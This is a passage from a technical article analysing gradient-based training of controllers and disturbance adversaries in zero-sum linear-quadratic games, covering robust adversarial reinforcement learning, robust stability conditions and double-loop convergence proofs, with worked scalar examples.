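where λmin is the smallest eigenvalue. Each step costs at least λmin(Q) times the squared length of the state, and the closer the spectral radius is to 1, the more slowly the state dies out. The bound tends to infinity at the edge of stability. A path along which the cost only falls can therefore never reach the edge.

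Here too, the distribution of the initial state has to cover every direction. If the initial state always lies in a direction that K stabilises, J can be finite even when other directions are unstable.

Gradient descent moves in discrete steps, however, and a large step can cross the barrier. If the scalar system starts at K = −4 with L = 0 and s = 1, a step size of 0.005 takes K to −5.70 and lowers the cost from 89.5 to 34.1. A step size of 0.02 would be safe near the optimum, but here it takes K to −10.8, far outside the stabilising interval. The step size must therefore suit the starting point. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) explains that J is smooth on any set of gains whose cost stays below a fixed level. One sufficiently small step size then works throughout that set, and because each step lowers the cost, K never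 leaves it. With gradient dominance, this means that K converges geometrically to the optimum.

### What the theorem leaves open

For the game, the stationary-point theorem identifies the point where training should stop, but it does not show that K and L remain stabilising until training reaches it. The barrier proof needs a positive cost for every nonzero state, whereas the game subtracts the adversary's penalty, so J can stay finite at the edge of stability. Where J does rise to infinity, the adversary has an incentive to move towards that edge because it maximises J. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no step size or condition on K that would keep the system stable if the controller took gradient steps against an adversary trained to its best response.

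The theorem also does not show that training reaches a stationary point, even if every pair along the way is stabilising. Convergence can fail even in a much simpler game, where one player picks k to minimise kl and the other picks l to maximise it. The only stationary point, (0, 0), is also the game's equilibrium. But if both players take gradient steps at the same time with step size η, each round multiplies their squared distance from that point by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards for any step size. Mazumdar and colleagues find that gradient play also has no guarantee of convergence in LQ games with general costs, even though the stationary points are again exactly the Nash equilibria.

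Near its equilibrium, the zero-sum LQ game is better behaved than kl. There, J curves upwards in K because Ru + B'P*B is positive definite, and downwards in L because Rw − C'P*C is too. In the scalar system, the two second derivatives are about 18.1s and −3.0s. This curvature damps the spiral, so sufficiently small simultaneous steps converge from any nearby pair. It does not guarantee convergence when training starts far from the equilibrium, or when one player moves far while the other stays fixed.

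## How alternating training destabilises the system

RARL trains the adversary for N_L steps with the controller fixed, then the controller for N_K steps with the adversary fixed. Pinto and colleagues reported that training against an adversary improved training stability on five simulated tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied the same alternating scheme to the scalar system and found two ways it destabilises the closed loop. If the controller starts out stable but not robust, the adversary can push the state to infinity during its first turn. Even a controller that starts out robust can destabilise the system during its own turn.

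Zhang and colleagues used exact gradients, and both failures persist at a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, so neither comes from noise or overly large steps. An unstable closed loop also ends the training and could permanently damage a real machine.

### A stable start that is not robust

Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 and L = 0. Without an adversary, the state shrinks to 0.63 of its size at each step, and the cost is 36.7s, 14% above the LQR optimum. Most engineers would consider this a reasonable first controller.

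The adversary now trains while K stays at −4.6. The scalar formula becomes

J(−4.6, L) = s(22.16 − 2.0736L²) / (1 − (0.63 + 0.15L)²).

A larger L raises the adversary's penalty, which lowers the numerator. It also makes the state decay more slowly, which lowers the denominator. The denominator reaches zero first, at L = 0.37/0.15 ≈ 2.47, where the numerator is still 9.54, so J tends to plus infinity at the edge of stability.

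| Adversary's gain L | Growth factor per step | Cost J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 36.7s |
| 1 | 0.78 | 51.3s |
| 2 | 0.93 | 103s |
| 2.4 | 0.99 | 513s |
| 2.46 | 0.999 | 4,808s |

At L = 2.47, the adversary pushes just hard enough to keep the state x from shrinking. At each step it incurs a penalty of 12.6x², while the controller incurs 22.2x² in state and control costs. The adversary therefore gains a net 9.5x² at every step, indefinitely.

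J has no stationary point in the range of L that keeps the system stable, so following the gradient increases J all the way to the edge of that range. Zhang and colleagues plot this path and report that Matlab cannot solve the corresponding Riccati equation. Smaller steps only delay the crossing. With the natural gradient and a step size of 0.005, the adversary crosses the edge after about 50 steps. With a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, it needs more than two billion steps, but it follows the same line because it has only one parameter to adjust.

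The disturbance penalty did not prevent this. Rw is well above the threshold of 0.8325, but that only guarantees that some controllers have a finite worst case, and K = −4.6 is not one of them.

### The robust stability condition

The same comparison works for any stabilising K in the scalar system. Let d = 2.7 + 0.45K be the growth factor without an adversary. To hold the state at a constant size, the adversary needs a gain of size (1 − |d|)/0.15. It makes a net gain there if its penalty is smaller than the cost of state and control, and a net loss if

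1 + K² < 2.0736 (1 − |d|)² / 0.0225.

If this inequality holds, J tends to minus infinity at the nearer edge of stability. It does the same at the farther edge, where the adversary needs a larger gain and incurs a larger penalty. A continuous function that falls to minus infinity at both ends of an interval has a maximum inside it, so a stabilising best response exists. If the inequality is reversed, J tends to plus infinity at the nearer edge and there is no best response.

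Taking square roots and rearranging gives

0.15√(1 + K²) / (1.44(1 − |d|)) < 1.

The left-hand side is the weighted H-infinity norm. The controller therefore has a finite and stabilising worst case exactly when it is robustly stabilising.

In the scalar system, K is stabilising between −8.22 and −3.78, but it is robustly stabilising only between about −6.66 and −4.95, which is less than 40% of that interval.

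| K | Cost without adversary | Weighted norm | Best response L(K) | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.60 | 36.7s | 1.33 | none | infinite |
| −5.20 (LQR) | 32.2s | 0.86 | 1.51 | 35.5s |
| −5.50 (equilibrium) | 32.9s | 0.75 | 0.88 | 34.0s |
| −6.00 | 37.0s | 0.63 | 0 | 37.0s |
| −6.60 | 48.1s | 0.95 | −2.56 | 54.1s |
| −7.00 | 62.7s | 1.34 | none | infinite |

A controller's cost without an adversary is a poor guide to its robustness. K = −4.6 and K = −6 have almost the same cost, but K = −4.6 has an infinite worst case and K = −6 has the lowest norm of all. K = −6.6 has a far higher cost than K = −4.6 but is robust. A designer who chose the starting controller by this cost could easily pick one that fails.

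With several state variables there is no single edge to check, but the same condition can take three equivalent forms. Zhang and colleagues define it through a Riccati equation. They require K to be stabilising and the equation

P = Q + K'Ru K + (A − BK)'P̃(A − BK), where P̃ is again the cost matrix P after the adversary has raised it,

to have a smallest positive semidefinite solution P_K, with Rw − C'P_K C positive definite. This is the game's backward solution with K fixed instead of optimised, so x'P_K x is the worst-case cost from state x. The best response is then

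L(K) = −(Rw − C'P_K C)⁻¹C'P_K(A − BK).

The word "smallest" is needed because the scalar equation can have two solutions that make Rw − C'PC positive. At K = −6.6, they are 54.12 and 75.88. The smaller is the worst-case cost in the table. The larger would give the adversary a gain that makes the state grow by a factor of 1.53 per step. At K = −4.6, the equation has no real solution.

At the endpoints of the robust interval, the two solutions merge, and under the best response the state neither shrinks nor grows. In their earlier paper on H-infinity constraints, Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by also requiring the closed loop to be stable under the worst disturbance.

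The second form replaces the equation with an inequality. There must be a positive definite P such that, for every state x and disturbance w that are not both zero,

x'(Q + K'Ru K)x − w'Rw w + y'Py < x'Px, where y = (A − BK)x + Cw is the next state.

The quantity x'Px can be thought of as a reserve for future costs. The inequality means that the reserve in the current state always covers the current stage cost plus the reserve needed in the next state, whatever the adversary does. Summing the inequality over time shows that the total cost can't exceed x(0)'Px(0). At K = −6.6, any P between 54.12 and 75.88 satisfies the inequality, but at K = −4.6 no P does.

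The third form is the norm condition, ‖T(K)‖∞ < 1, with the disturbance weighted by Rw. The three forms are equivalent by the bounded real lemma. For a fixed K, the inequality is linear in P, so a standard semidefinite-programming solver can check whether K is robustly stabilising. *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) lists several other matrix inequalities that test the same bound. The norm is more useful without a model because engineers can estimate it from experiments. A designer can also fix a bad initial K by lowering the norm before training begins.

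### A robust start that fails anyway

Zhang and colleagues' other example starts at K = −6.6, inside the robust interval. Without an adversary, the growth factor is −0.27, so the controller overshoots slightly and the state changes sign at every step. The adversary's best response is to enlarge the overshoot. It settles at L = −2.5606, which changes the growth factor to −0.654 and raises J from 48.1s to 54.1s. So far, the results agree with the bounded real lemma.

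Now L stays fixed and the controller trains. At this L, the quantity 1 − Rw L² is about −12.6, so

J(K, −2.5606) = s(K² − 12.6) / (1 − (2.316 + 0.45K)²).

At first the controller moves in a sensible direction and reduces the overshoot. J falls to 12.5s at K = −5 and reaches zero at about K = −3.55. Beyond that point, a larger state lowers J, as in the earlier example with K = 0. At the edge of stability, K ≈ −2.92, the numerator is about −4.0, so J tends to minus infinity. J decreases from K = −6.6 to this edge without a stationary point.

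One reviewer of Zhang and colleagues' paper called its discussion of this failure very vague, and the paper does say little about the mechanism. The main cause is that L was a good attack only against the old controller. The disturbance adds −0.38x to the next state, which pushes it away from the sign of the current state. While the controller overshoots, this push makes the overshoot worse. Once K rises above −6, the controller no longer overshoots, and the same push helps bring the state back to zero. The adversary is then helping the controller while still incurring a penalty for the disturbance, so J can fall to 12.5s at K = −5. This is far below the equilibrium value of 33.97s, the lowest any controller could achieve against an adversary that kept adapting.

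The controller comes to depend on this help. It leaves the robust interval at K = −4.95. At K = −3.78 it can no longer stabilise the system alone, although the pair is still stable. When the pair reaches its stability limit, the controller alone would let the state grow by a factor of 1.38 per step.

Both examples fail because one player is asked for a best response to a frozen opponent when none exists. With K fixed at −4.6, the adversary tries to increase J, which has no upper bound. With L fixed at −2.5606, the controller tries to decrease J, which has no lower bound. Neither player has made an optimisation error, and a better optimiser would only reach the edge sooner.

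The controller's turn also has a safe range. In the scalar system, the controller has a stabilising best response only when L lies between about −2.22 and 3.50. Bu and colleagues give a simpler sufficient condition, that Q − L'Rw L be positive definite, and warn that the controller's lowest cost can be minus infinity when this matrix is negative. The sufficient condition is stricter than necessary, since even the equilibrium gain L* violates it in the scalar system.

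If both players always train to their best responses, beginning with the adversary, the scalar formulas give failure from any starting K between −6.66, the lower end of the robust interval, and about −6.26. This range includes K = −6.6 and covers roughly a quarter of the robust interval. Training converges from any start between about −6.26 and −4.95. Near the equilibrium, each full round halves the controller's distance from K* and moves it to the other side of K*.

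Training fails on the controller's first turn only when the initial K is below about −6.57, as with K = −6.6. When the initial K is between −6.57 and −6.26, training takes longer to fail. From K = −6.5, for example, the adversary settles at L = −1.66, and the controller's best response is K = −4.31. That pair is stable, but K = −4.31 lies outside the robust interval, so the adversary destabilises the system on its next turn. Training can therefore bring even a controller that starts robust to the situation in the first example.

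Zhang and colleagues use N_K = N_L = 100 and a step size of 0.005 in this example. By the scalar formula, 100 steps of that size take the adversary only about halfway to −2.56, and it needs several hundred to get close. The conclusion still holds, because with L about halfway there, the controller's 100 steps take K to about −4.5, and the adversary then crosses the edge of stability within its next 100.

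The paper cites earlier work in game theory showing that best-response dynamics need not converge. In a game such as rock-paper-scissors, the players cycle but every move has a best reply, whereas in the LQ game a player can reach a gain to which the other has no best reply.

### Low cost without stability

In ordinary LQR, a finite cost is evidence that the closed loop is stable, because of the cost barrier. Bu and colleagues point out that this inference fails in the game. The total cost can be finite while the state grows without limit if the adversary's penalty exactly offsets the costs of state and control, so that the growing part of the state adds nothing to the stage cost.

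In the first example, K = −4.6 and L ≈ 3.27 form such a pair. The penalty equals the cost of state and control, so every stage cost is zero and J = 0, yet the state grows by 12% per step. For L between 2.47 and 3.27, the total cost is plus infinity, the worst possible outcome for the controller. For any larger L it is minus infinity, the best possible outcome, even though the adversary pushes harder and the state grows faster.

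An unstable system's exact cost is finite only by coincidence, but every simulation stops after some number of steps, so its measured cost is always finite and can be misleadingly low without any coincidence. In the second example, just past the edge of stability at K = −2.9 and L = −2.5606, the state grows by only about 1.1% per step. Over 100 steps, the cost is about −1,480s, compared with 54.1s when the controller's turn began, which would look like an enormous improvement to anyone watching only the training loss. Logging the size of the state, or the adversary's penalty separately from the other costs, would reveal the instability.

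Bu and colleagues consider adding stability to the objective by giving the controller an infinite cost, and the adversary an infinitely bad payoff, for choosing a gain that cannot belong to any stabilising pair. In the scalar system this rule excludes nothing, because for any K there is some L that cancels the state. Excluding every unstable pair would be stricter, but a gradient method would still need a way to stay inside the stabilising set. Bu and colleagues note that projecting onto the allowed gains is difficult because they have no simple description, and they look for update rules that need no projection.

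Even the worst-case cost barely indicates that K is about to leave the robust interval. It rises only to 48.4s as K approaches the upper end, −4.95, and is infinite beyond it. At the lower end it rises only to 64.7s. Zhang and colleagues explain in their paper on H-infinity constraints why this differs from LQR. In LQR, the cost of a fixed gain solves a linear equation, whereas the worst-case cost solves a quadratic one, whose two solutions can merge at a finite value and then disappear.

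As a result, lowering the worst-case cost at every step is not enough to keep K robust. For example, a step from K = −6.6 to the upper end of the robust interval would reduce that cost from 54.1s to 48.4s but leave the controller about to lose its robustness. The double-loop method therefore has to choose its steps more carefully.

### Is the condition only a convenience?

Another reviewer objected that the robust stability condition mainly makes a critical term in the analysis easy to handle. The reviewer wanted an assumption on A, B and C instead, and noted that the paper did not rigorously prove the condition necessary. After Zhang and colleagues replied, the reviewer accepted that the problem was interesting but still found the explanation of the assumptions unsatisfactory. The area chair recommended the paper anyway, judging that identifying the instabilities and addressing them in the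 LQ setting was a sufficient contribution.

Zhang and colleagues say the condition is almost necessary for the adversary's problem to have a finite solution, and cite a textbook on H-infinity control. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* proves a version of this for games with a fixed number of steps, where the adversary can make the total cost arbitrarily large if K lies outside the robust set and its boundary. The word "almost" refers only to the boundary. In the scalar system, a controller at the upper end of the robust interval has a worst-case cost of 48.4s, which the cost approaches as L tends to 3.50 but no stabilising adversary attains.

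The finite-horizon result also shows that these failures can occur in games of finite length. Suppose the controller uses K = −4.6 at every step, the final state x costs x², and the adversary may use a different gain at each step. Solving backwards gives a finite worst-case cost for games of up to six steps. With six steps, it is about 196 times the square of the initial state. With seven, the penalty on a disturbance at the first step is smaller than the later cost it causes, so the worst-case cost is infinite.

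Whether training can begin safely depends on the starting controller as well as the system, so an assumption on A, B and C could not replace the condition. Such an assumption can ensure that an equilibrium exists, but the scalar system has one and K = −4.6 still fails. A stronger assumption could not make every stabilising gain robust either. As K approaches the edge of its stabilising interval, the denominator of the norm tends to zero and the norm tends to infinity. So if the disturbance affects the state at all, every such system has stabilising gains that aren't robust, however large Rw is.

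The reviewer's point about necessity is stronger when the adversary does not train to its best response. The proof concerns whether a best response exists, but an adversary that takes only a few steps per turn may never get near the edge of stability before the controller reacts. Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that this kind of alternating training sometimes converges even when the initial controller is not robustly stabilising. They left open exactly which starting conditions it needs.

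## Double-loop updates that provably converge

Alternating training fails when a player trains to the end against an opponent that stands still and has left it no best response. In a double-loop update, only one player ever trains to the end. The outer player takes a single small step, and the inner player then trains to its best response before the outer player may step again. With the controller as the outer player, the loop is

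```
start from some K
repeat
    train L to its best response to K     # inner loop
    take one small step on K              # outer loop
until K stops changing
```

A double-loop update is the alternating scheme with N_K = 1 and N_L large enough that the adversary always reaches its best response. Three papers prove convergence for loops of this kind. They differ in which player is in the outer loop and in how they ensure that the inner player always has a best response. All three proofs use exact gradients and exact best responses.

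The outer player needs the slope of the worst-case cost J(K, L(K)) and can compute it without knowing how L(K) changes with K. J is flat in L at a best response, so a small shift in L has no first-order effect, and the slope is ∇K J at L = L(K). Bu and colleagues point out that Danskin's theorem, the usual justification for this step, assumes that the inner player always chooses from the same compact set. In the LQ game, the set of stabilising replies changes with the outer player's gain and is not compact, so they rely on a variant that requires only a unique best response at every nearby gain.

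### The adversary as the outer player

In their 2019 paper on Nash equilibria, Zhang and colleagues made the adversary the outer player because they could not show that the system stays stable under gradient steps on K. Although the controller seems the more natural choice, since the aim is a controller with a low worst-case cost, both orders have the same target when the game has an equilibrium. The adversary's best choice against a controller that always adapts and the controller's best choice against an adversary that always adapts belong to the same pair.

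The swap makes the inner problem easier. For a fixed L, the controller's problem is ordinary LQR with A − CL in place of A and Q − L'Rw L in place of Q. If Q − L'Rw L is positive definite, every nonzero state adds to the controller's cost. The cost barrier and gradient dominance then hold again, and the inner loop converges at a linear rate, so each step shrinks the error by at least a constant factor.

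To keep the inner problem in this form, Zhang and colleagues restrict L to the gains for which Q − L'Rw L − ζI is positive semidefinite, where ζ is a small positive number. If an outer step takes L outside this set, they project it onto the nearest gain in the set, which is unique because the set is convex and compact. Every L in the set gives the controller a solvable LQR problem, so the pair is stabilising after each outer step, whatever the step size.

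The theorem assumes that the initial state has a full-rank covariance and that both Rw − C'P*C and Q − L*'Rw L* are positive definite. The last condition puts the equilibrium inside the projection set for small enough ζ. With suitable step sizes, the plain, natural and Gauss-Newton updates all converge. The global rate is O(1/t), meaning that the average squared length of the projected step, measured relative to the step size, is at most a constant divided by t over the first t outer steps. Near the equilibrium, the outer problem also has gradient dominance, and convergence is linear.

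### What the projection costs

In the scalar system, Q − L'Rw L is positive only when |L| is below 1/1.44 ≈ 0.694, but L* is 0.883, so the projected method cannot reach the equilibrium. The adversary moves to the edge of the set and stays there because the projection undoes each further step. The controller's best response at the edge is K ≈ −5.44 instead of −5.50.

Zhang and colleagues note that without the condition on L*, the projected steps still shrink to zero at the stated rate, but the set may not contain the equilibrium and the local linear rate may fail. A projected step of zero length therefore does not prove that training has reached the equilibrium.

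Here the error hardly matters, since the worst-case cost of K = −5.44 is 34.02s, against 33.97s at the equilibrium. It matters much more if Rw falls to 1. The equilibrium is then at about (−5.85, 1.95), but the projection keeps |L| below 1. The controller's best response at that edge is K ≈ −5.55, whose weighted H-infinity norm is 1.06. The method would therefore return a controller that is not robustly stabilising, which means the adversary can destabilise it.

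Bu and colleagues object that the condition on L* is non-standard in the LQ literature and needs a justification beyond its use in the algorithm. They add that the designer must know a suitable ζ in advance, although it depends on the unknown L*, and must be able to project onto the resulting set. Zhang and colleagues had said that the projection is mainly for the analysis and that their simulations often converged without it. This is a fair defence of the algorithm, but the theorem still depends on the projection. In their paper on H-infinity constraints, Zhang and colleagues themselves call the assumption more restrictive than those normally used in robust control.

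Under the assumptions of the 2019 theorem, K* stabilises A − CL for every L in the set. This answers another of Bu and colleagues' objections, that the controller may be unable to stabilise A − CL for some L in the set. When the controller uses K*, x'P*x is at least the current stage cost plus the value of x'P*x at the next state, whatever the disturbance. If w = −Lx with L in the set, the stage cost is at least ζ times the squared length of the state, so x'P*x keeps decreasing and the state converges to zero. The objection applies only to games in which P* is not positive definite, which Bu and colleagues also want to cover.

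### Dropping the projection

Bu and colleagues call the outer player the leader and the inner player the follower, after the Stackelberg model in economics, in which one firm moves first and another reacts. The follower may use any of the three gradient updates as long as it reaches its best response, but the leader must use natural gradient or quasi-Newton steps.

Suppose that the adversary leads, and let P be the value matrix when the controller plays its best response to the current L. The size of a safe step depends on the matrix

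O = Rw − C'PC + C'PB(Ru + B'PB)⁻¹B'PC.

O measures the net penalty on extra disturbance after the controller adjusts its action in the same step. At the equilibrium of the scalar system, O is 1.98, compared with 1.31 for Rw − C'PC, which holds the control fixed. The quasi-Newton update multiplies the natural gradient by O⁻¹. The natural gradient update is safe for step sizes up to one over the largest eigenvalue of O.

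To prove stability, Bu and colleagues substitute the old P into the follower's Riccati equation for the new L. The two sides are no longer equal, but for a step of the permitted size their difference is positive semidefinite. A known theorem on Riccati inequalities then implies that the new equation has a solution at least as large as the old P, with closed-loop eigenvalues of absolute value at most 1.

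An eigenvalue of absolute value exactly 1 would still spoil stability. If there were one, the new closed loop would leave the length of some eigenvector v unchanged. The inequality would then imply that the leader's step is zero along v, and comparing the old and new costs shows that the follower's gain along v would also be unchanged. The old closed loop would therefore have acted on v in the same way, which is impossible because the old pair was stabilising.

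This argument assumes that the controller can stabilise the system against the new L. Bu and colleagues prove this by moving gradually from the old L to the new one. If the controller lost the ability to stabilise the system at some point, the value matrices up to that point would stay between the old P and P*. Their limit would then give a stabilising controller at that point, contradicting the assumption that none exists there.

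With natural gradient steps, the leader converges at a global sublinear rate, which becomes linear near the equilibrium. With quasi-Newton steps and η = ½, the rate is quadratic, meaning the gap between the current and the equilibrium cost is at most a constant q times the square of the previous gap. Bu and colleagues call this rate global because the bound holds from the first step. If the gap starts out larger than 1/q, the bound alone allows it to grow, and only the proof that the cost never moves away from the equilibrium value shows that it doesn't. Convergence becomes fast once the gap is small enough.

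In the scalar system, the adversary can start at L = 0, where the controller's best response is the LQR gain, −5.20. One quasi-Newton step takes L to 0.877, and the next takes it to 0.8834, which is L* to four decimal places. The controller's gain goes from −5.20 to −5.494 and then to −5.496. The first step exceeds the projection's limit of 0.694 without destabilizing the system.

This order of play would also have prevented the failure at K = −4.6 and L = 0, where ordinary alternating training drives the state to infinity. The controller trains first, moving K from −4.6 to −5.20, and the adversary then takes one step instead of training to the end. More generally, L = 0 is a valid start whenever the controller can stabilise the undisturbed system and the usual conditions on Q hold. Bu and colleagues warn that finding any other suitable starting gain is not trivial.

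Unlike in the projected method, the controller may also lead. Bu and colleagues give one condition for each order of play. If the adversary leads, both O and Ru + B'P*B must be positive definite at the equilibrium. If the controller leads, Rw − C'P*C must be positive definite, and so must the curvature matrix of the controller's one-step problem when the adversary reacts. When P* is positive definite, as in H-infinity control, the requirement on Rw − C'P*C implies all the others, so either player can lead. In games where only the condition for a leading controller holds, the controller has to lead, because the adversary's objective as leader may not be differentiable near L*.

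### The controller as the outer player

If the adversary leads, the pair remains stable throughout training, but the controller's gain alone may not be robust until training ends. With Rw = 1, for example, the adversary-led scheme still reaches the equilibrium from L = 0 in about two quasi-Newton steps. But its first controller is the LQR gain, whose norm is 1.24, so a stronger adversary could destabilise it. This is a drawback for anyone who trains on a real machine or may have to stop early.

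In their 2020 paper on robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), Zhang and colleagues make the controller the outer player and require its initial gain K to be robustly stabilising. By the bounded real lemma, the adversary has a finite best response to this K. They prove that every later K is also robustly stabilising, so the inner problem remains solvable and the designer can stop after any update of K and have a robust controller.

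The controller takes natural gradient steps,

K ← K − 2ηE, with E = (Ru + B'P̃B)K − B'P̃A.

Here P is the worst-case cost matrix for the current K, and P̃ is again P after the adversary has raised it. This E is the same bracket as in the ordinary natural gradient, Ru K − B'PM, evaluated at the adversary's best response. The step size may be at most

η = 1 / (2‖Ru + B'P̃B‖).

In the inner loop, the adversary also takes natural gradient steps, starting from a gain that keeps the system stable. L = 0 works because a robustly stabilising K stabilises the system on its own. Maximising J over L is the same as minimising −J, an LQR problem whose state cost, −Q − K'Ru K, is negative, so the usual cost barrier is missing. Zhang and colleagues adapt Bu and colleagues' argument about marginal eigenvalues to show that the pair (K, L) stays stable anyway, and that the inner loop converges at a linear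 rate if its step size is at most 1/(2‖Rw − C'PC‖), where P is the value matrix of the current pair.

For K = −6.6 in the scalar system, four inner steps of the largest allowed size take L from 0 to −1.96, −2.51, −2.560 and then −2.5606, whereas the adversary needs several hundred steps with a step size of 0.005.

### Why the old Riccati solution certifies the new gain

The proof that K stays robust comes from Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper on H-infinity constraints. They minimise an upper bound on the nominal cost among controllers whose H-infinity norm is below γ. They compute the worst case by solving a Riccati equation instead of training an adversary, but the natural gradient step on K is the same. Different upper bounds multiply the gradient by different matrices, which the natural gradient removes.

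An algorithm is implicitly regularised if every gain it produces stays in the robust set without a projection. The term comes from work on non-convex problems such as training neural networks and completing matrices with missing entries, where an algorithm may behave as if it had an added constraint. Two more obvious safeguards have drawbacks. Projecting onto the robust set is hard because the set is defined by the H-infinity norm, which depends on the system's response at every frequency. Cutting the step size whenever a step leaves the set may stall, because the cost is not smooth enough to guarantee that a constant step size will eventually suffice.

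Implicit regularisation needs neither and relies instead on the second form of the robust stability condition, the inequality that makes x'Px a valid storage function under any disturbance. A matrix P that satisfies this inequality for some gain certifies that gain as robustly stabilising. The proof shows that the current gain's P, with a small correction, also certifies the next gain.

Begin with the current gain K. Its worst-case cost matrix P satisfies the Riccati equation

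Q + K'Ru K + (A − BK)'P̃(A − BK) = P.

The left side is the reserve that K requires under the worst disturbance, and the right side is the reserve available. They are equal.

Now hold P and P̃ fixed and change the gain to K + D. The left side is quadratic in the gain, so its change has an exact expression:

D'E + E'D + D'(Ru + B'P̃B)D.

Since the natural gradient step is D = −2ηE, the change equals

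−4ηE'E + 4η²E'(Ru + B'P̃B)E.

The first term is the decrease from moving in the right direction, and the second is the increase from moving too far. When η is at most 1/(2‖Ru + B'P̃B‖), the second term cancels at most half of the first, so the total is at most −2ηE'E. The new gain therefore requires no more reserve than the old one had, in any direction of the state.

This is almost the certificate needed, but the bounded real lemma requires a strict inequality, and the two sides may still be equal in directions where E is zero. The proof so far shows only that the norm is at most 1.

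To obtain strict inequality, Zhang and colleagues enlarge the reserve slightly. Let M be the closed loop under K and the adversary's best response. It is stable, so the equation S = I + M'SM has a positive definite solution S. Replace P with P + αS for a small α > 0. The available reserve grows by αS, but the reserve required grows by only about αM'SM. The difference is αI, which is positive in every direction and exceeds the remaining terms when α is small enough. A small α also keeps Rw − C'PC positive definite. The enlarged P certifies the new gain. (Because α may have to be arbitrarily small, *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* needs a different argument for gradients estimated from samples.)

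The worst-case cost matrix of the new gain is no larger than P, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. P̃ shrinks along with P, so a step size that is safe at the start remains safe throughout training. The guarantee in the game depends on the direction of the step as well as its length, whereas in LQR any sufficiently small step that lowers the cost preserves stability.

The plain gradient shows why the direction matters. It moves K by −2ηEΣ, where Σ is the state correlation matrix, so the leading part of the change becomes

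−2η(ΣE'E + E'EΣ).

Although Σ and E'E are both positive semidefinite, this sum need not be. If E'E has entries 1 and 0 on its diagonal, and Σ has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the sum has a negative eigenvalue. Even a tiny plain gradient step would then increase the required reserve in some direction, although it lowers the average cost. The old P would no longer certify the new gain, but the new gain might still be robust. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether plain gradient steps preserve robustness, and Bu and colleagues have the same difficulty with plain steps for the leader. The problem cannot occur with a single state, because Σ is then a positive number.

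### A run from K = −6.6

At K = −6.6 in the scalar system, P is 54.12 and the adversary raises it to P̃ = 131.1. This makes Ru + B'P̃B equal to 27.55 and limits the step size to 0.0181. A step of this maximum size moves K to −5.78. Because the system has one state, this is also the Gauss-Newton step with η = ½, which minimizes the quadratic in the proof. The step reduces the required reserve from 54.12 to 35.69, while 54.12 is available.

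Because a quadratic is symmetric about its minimum, the old P certifies every gain between −6.6 and its mirror image, −4.96. The robust interval ends just beyond that, at about −4.95. The controller could therefore safely take a step almost twice as long. Bu and colleagues' bound for a leading controller allows up to twice the step size, since it requires only that the penalty for moving too far not exceed the improvement.

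The run continues as follows if the controller recalculates the largest allowed step each time.

| Outer steps taken | K | Adversary's best response L(K) | Growth factor of the pair | Worst-case value P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.600 | −2.561 | −0.654 | 54.12 |
| 1 | −5.782 | 0.400 | 0.158 | 34.98 |
| 2 | −5.517 | 0.847 | 0.345 | 33.98 |
| 3 | −5.496 | 0.883 | 0.359 | 33.97 |

Training to a full best response starts from the same pair and moves in the same direction, but it ends in instability because L stays frozen at −2.56. In the double loop, the adversary responds after the first step and its gain changes sign, so the controller has no outdated attack to exploit.

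The controller's single step must also have the right length. A Gauss-Newton step for the problem with L frozen divides by Ru + B'PB = 11.96 instead of 27.55. It ends at K = −4.72, outside the robust interval, where the adversary's next inner loop has no solution. The matrix P̃ shortens the step by including the adversary's reaction in the curvature.

The theorem covers every starting gain in the robust interval, including those from which alternating best responses fail. It does not cover K = −4.6, where the first inner loop would never finish.

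### What the sublinear rate means

For the double loop, Zhang and colleagues prove a global rate of O(1/N) over N outer steps. The proof adds up the reductions in P. Each step reduces the trace of P by at least 2η times the squared size of E, and P cannot fall below P*. The average squared size of E over N steps is therefore at most

(Tr P₀ − Tr P*) / (2ηN),

where P₀ belongs to the starting gain.

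This bound controls the average of E, not the distance from K to K*, and it can be a poor guide to how fast K converges. For the run from K = −6.6, with the step size fixed at its initial limit, the bound on the sum of the squares of E is 555. The actual sum is about 524, which is close to the bound because the first step alone contributes 508. After that step, the error in K falls to about 0.57 of its previous value at each step, which is linear convergence. K comes within 0.001 of K* after twelve steps.

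Recalculating the limit makes the run converge even faster. The error falls from 1.10 to 0.29, 0.021 and 0.0001, with each new value between 0.23 and 0.30 times the square of the previous one. Zhang and colleagues prove this quadratic convergence for Gauss-Newton steps near the optimum, under the added condition that the disturbance can push the state in every direction. They do not prove a linear rate from every starting point, because they establish gradient dominance only near the optimum.

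With natural gradient steps, the projected method has essentially the same proven rates as the two later methods. Its Gauss-Newton version is proven to converge only linearly near the equilibrium, whereas Bu and colleagues' quasi-Newton steps converge quadratically. Dropping the projection also let the method reach the equilibrium in a wider class of games, and making the controller the outer player keeps every intermediate controller robust.

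| | Zhang and colleagues, on Nash equilibria | Bu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, on RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer player | Adversary | Either | Controller |
| Outer update | Plain, natural or Gauss-Newton, with projection | Natural or quasi-Newton | Natural |
| Main extra condition | Q − L*'Rw L* positive definite | A curvature condition for the chosen leader | Rw − C'P*C positive definite |
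| Starting gain | L inside the projection set | One with a stabilising best response (L = 0 usually works) | Robustly stabilising K |
| What keeps the system stable | Projection of L | Old P reused in the follower's Riccati equation | Old P certifies the new K |
| Global rate | O(1/t) | Sublinear (natural), quadratic (quasi-Newton) | O(1/N) |
| Rate near the equilibrium | Linear | Linear (natural), quadratic (quasi-Newton) | Linear |
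| Result in the scalar system | Stops at L ≈ 0.69, K ≈ −5.44 | Reaches the equilibrium from L = 0 in two steps | Reaches the equilibrium from K = −6.6 in three steps |

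## Simultaneous updates and incomplete inner loops

The double-loop proofs require the adversary to reach its best response before every controller step. Each inner step needs new trials, so practitioners usually stop the adversary early or update both players at once. In their RARL paper, Zhang and colleagues tested both shortcuts and found that they usually reach the equilibrium from a robustly stabilising start. They left global convergence to future work, and it still appears to be an open question. Existing proofs cover either small steps near the equilibrium or global convergence in games that differ from this one in important ways.

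### Stopping the adversary early

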